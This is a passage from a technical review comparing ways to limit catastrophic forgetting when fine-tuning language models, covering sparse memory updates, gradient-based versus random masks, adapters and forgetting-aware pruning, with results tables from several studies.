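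The mask changes with each batch, so the method stores no task masks. It stores only the background counts, which would take about 2 MB at 16 bits each. There are about a billion memory values, so the method applies masking to a network that has already been made much larger.

The lookup also acts as a forward mask. Training updates only the values and keeps the queries and keys frozen, so the output stays exactly the same for any input that retrieves none of the updated slots. Outputs for other inputs can still change, so the method avoids updating slots that general text often retrieves.

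Lin and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 trivia facts in sequence and measured forgetting on Natural Questions, a separate test of factual knowledge. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory updates, which learned at least as many of the new facts as the other two methods. The LoRA baseline used one shared adapter that stayed active throughout.

Those figures are harder to compare because the baselines apparently used a model without a memory layer, and the memory model started with higher scores. But the memory layer alone doesn't explain the result, because fully fine-tuning the memory model caused severe forgetting. Training every slot that a batch retrieved also caused forgetting, though less. Ranking slots only by how often the batch used them caused more forgetting than ranking them by TF-IDF, especially when the method trained just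 50 slots.

The other difference is the optimizer. The baselines used AdamW, while the sparse updates used plain gradient descent, which worked better for them. The researchers report that sparse updates also forgot less when all methods used AdamW. Plain gradient descent made the baselines forget less but learn less:

| Method with plain gradient descent | New facts | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
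| Lowest learning rates, almost no change | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.58 | 0.09 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 |
| Full fine-tuning, learning rate 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 |

*Scores from 0 to 1.*

The model trained with LoRA lost about a third of its original score and the fully fine-tuned model lost almost two thirds, when both had learned a similar amount. The model trained with sparse updates scored above 0.7 on the new facts.

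The background counts stay fixed during training, so they protect the model's original knowledge but not the facts learned during training. A later fact can overwrite an earlier one if both use the same slots. In this experiment, a thousand facts with 500 slots each could change at most half the pool, but a stream of a hundred thousand facts would have to reuse slots heavily.

### Adding memory to an existing model

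Most pretrained models have no memory layers. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) added them to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, by replacing the feedforward blocks in three layers. This damaged the model, so they trained the new layers on general instructions to restore its abilities before training it on new facts.

They also tested a second way to choose slots, based on how much a batch's use of memory differs from normal use. If $p_i$ is slot $i$'s share of the batch's retrievals and $q_i$ is its estimated share in background text, the score is

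$$s_i = p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero. This is the slot's contribution to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. Since $q_i$ is proportional to $n_i + 1$, the new score equals the TF-IDF score plus a term that depends only on $p_i$ and constants. The two methods treat rare background slots alike and differ only in how much they favor slots that the batch uses often.

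Neither score was consistently better. The TF-IDF version forgot slightly less when the model learned from a trivia dataset, and the new score gave more stable results on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions. With full fine-tuning, the model learned less in the same number of steps and got worse at arithmetic. Goyal and colleagues didn't test an adapter. Their comparison also covers only learning after the repair, so it doesn't measure how much ability the original model lost when three of its layers were replaced.

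### Choosing weights by gradient or at random

A mask is useful only if it picks the right weights. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Static Gradient Attribution Underperforms a Density-Matched Random Mask on Loss-Based Forgetting*, using a LoRA adapter on Qwen2.5-3B. They trained about 1.65 million weights, 10% of those in the adapter's $B$ matrices, and froze the rest of the adapter. They chose these weights either by taking those with the largest average gradients on 64 general instructions or by picking the same number at random.

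For a fair test, both versions had to choose weights from $B$ alone. LoRA normally starts with $B = 0$ so that the adapter has no effect at first. The gradient for $A$ is proportional to $B$, so it is also zero at the start, and a gradient-based choice made before training cannot select weights in $A$. Any earlier comparison that let the random mask use both matrices would have changed how the weights were chosen and also which matrices they could come from.

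The model learned code, medicine, law, mathematics and creative writing, in that order. By the end, the loss on the first four tasks had risen by an average of 0.294 with random masks and 0.449 with gradient-based ones. The rise was smaller with random masks in all seven runs, and in all four runs on a different model, Phi-2. Part of the reason is that the model learned each task better at first with gradient-based masks, so it had more to forget. Even so, the final loss on old tasks was lower with random masks in six of the seven runs.

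Gradients may still be useful for protecting weights. SPG slows changes to weights with large gradients. Sun and colleagues tested the reverse, training the weights with the largest gradients, which may be the ones where a change does the most damage. Their mask also stays the same for all tasks, so every task can overwrite the same 10% of weights, which a cumulative mask would prevent.

Medicine alone accounted for about four fifths of the difference in loss, and that difference didn't carry over clearly to accuracy. On medicine and law, the two tasks with fixed answer options, the gradient-based mask retained 0.94 points more on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.91 to +4.80. The experiment does establish that a random mask is a necessary control. Sun and colleagues note that a random mask also avoids the gradient calculation, which is equal to 12.8% of the training steps for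 one task.

### Adapters and masked updates on the same models

Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2-7B separately on each of several tasks, then tested the models on general knowledge, Chinese exams, arithmetic and coding. V-SoftMask and CoFiTune both multiply updates by coefficients, as a soft mask does.

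The results in the table are averages over five tasks: judging whether one sentence implies another, answering questions from Wikipedia, resolving ambiguous pronouns, understanding written passages, and taking medical exams.

| Method | Llama: old abilities | Llama: new task | Qwen: old abilities | Qwen: new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 62.0 | 63.5 | 75.6 | 60.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 20.8 | 79.2 | 26.7 | 77.6 |
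| V-SoftMask | 49.9 | 79.1 | 66.9 | 77.6 |
| CoFiTune | 60.7 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 76.8 |
| LoRA | 60.3 | 78.4 | 73.5 | 76.6 |
| Forgetting-aware pruning | 61.9 | 79.3 | 74.7 | 77.6 |

CoFiTune and LoRA score almost the same on both measures, and which one scores higher depends on the task. On Llama, LoRA preserved more old knowledge than CoFiTune after training on Wikipedia questions (62.0 against 59.6) but less after training on medical exams (56.5 against 60.3). V-SoftMask learned the new tasks as well as full fine-tuning did but lost much more old knowledge than CoFiTune or LoRA, so the choice of mask matters more here than the choice between masks and adapters.

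Full fine-tuning probably looks worse than it is because the model may no longer answer in the expected form, as in Lei and colleagues' experiment. After training on the sentence task, Llama scored 0% on coding and 25.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25%.

The last method in the table, which Huang and colleagues introduced, applies its mask after training instead of during it. It takes a fully fine-tuned model, scores the change $\Delta w$ in each weight, and resets the lowest-scoring weights to their old values. With $w$ as the original weight and $m$ as the average size of the original weights in the same matrix, the score simplifies to

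$$s = |\Delta w|\left(1 - \frac{m}{|w|}\right)$$

Large changes to large weights score highest, and any change to a weight smaller than average scores below zero. The reasoning is that a change disrupts old knowledge more if it is large relative to the weight. The method needs no old data, but training still takes as much memory as full fine-tuning.

Undoing part of an update also works on adapters. An adapter trained for medical exams lowered Llama's score on its old abilities to 56.5. Undoing 3% of the adapter's changes raised that score to 61.5, while the medical score fell from 64.0 to 63.2. A small part of the adapter's update evidently caused most of the damage.

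In all these tests, the adapter was on while the model answered general questions. With separate adapters and a reliable router, the system would switch the adapter off for those questions, and Llama would score exactly 62.0. A masked model can switch off its changes only if it stores them separately. If training changed only 10% of eight billion weights, the values alone would take 1.6 GB per task at 16 bits each, far more than a typical adapter.

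### The number of trainable weights changes the ranking

An adapter trains well under a tenth of a model's weights, while a soft mask may train nearly all of them. Iordache, Burceanu and Dascalu (2026), in *Same Methods, Different Rankings*, tested whether comparisons between methods survive a change of that kind. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and varied how many of its eight blocks could change, freezing the rest throughout. These are their results on ten tasks from CIFAR-100, with task labels:

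| Method | Last block | Last three blocks | All eight blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online elastic weight consolidation | 52% | 62% | 65% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Gradient episodic memory | 52% | 57% | 71% |
| Learning without forgetting | 62% | 75% | 80% |
| DER | 63% | 75% | 80% |

When all eight blocks were trainable instead of one, gradient episodic memory rose from a tie for last place to third, while synaptic intelligence, which penalizes changes to important weights, fell from third place to last. The paper introduces DER as a growth method, but its settings and later description match replay with stored outputs, so these results provide little evidence about growth.

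Iordache and colleagues measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Its average ranged from 0.49 to 0.79 across five datasets. Five methods form ten pairs, so a value of 0.49 means that, on average, about two and a half pairs switch order when the number of trainable blocks changes.

Iordache and colleagues kept each method's settings fixed, and separate tuning might have reduced the disagreement. They also didn't test pretrained models, adapters or sparse masks. But they cite an earlier study that found similar changes in ranking between LoRA and full fine-tuning, so the best method for training an adapter may not be the best for training the whole model.

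Task order can matter as much as the choice of mask. When Sun and colleagues reversed the order of their five tasks, which they did in only one run, forgetting changed by more than it differed between any of their masks. MILE's longest sequence also has five tasks, and Huang and colleagues trained on at most two in a row. The prompt experiments reached 50 tasks, but only on images, and the stream of 1,000 trivia facts was uniform. None of these studies compares separate, routed adapters with a cumulative gradient mask on the same language model, so the evidence on saturation still comes mainly from small image networks.
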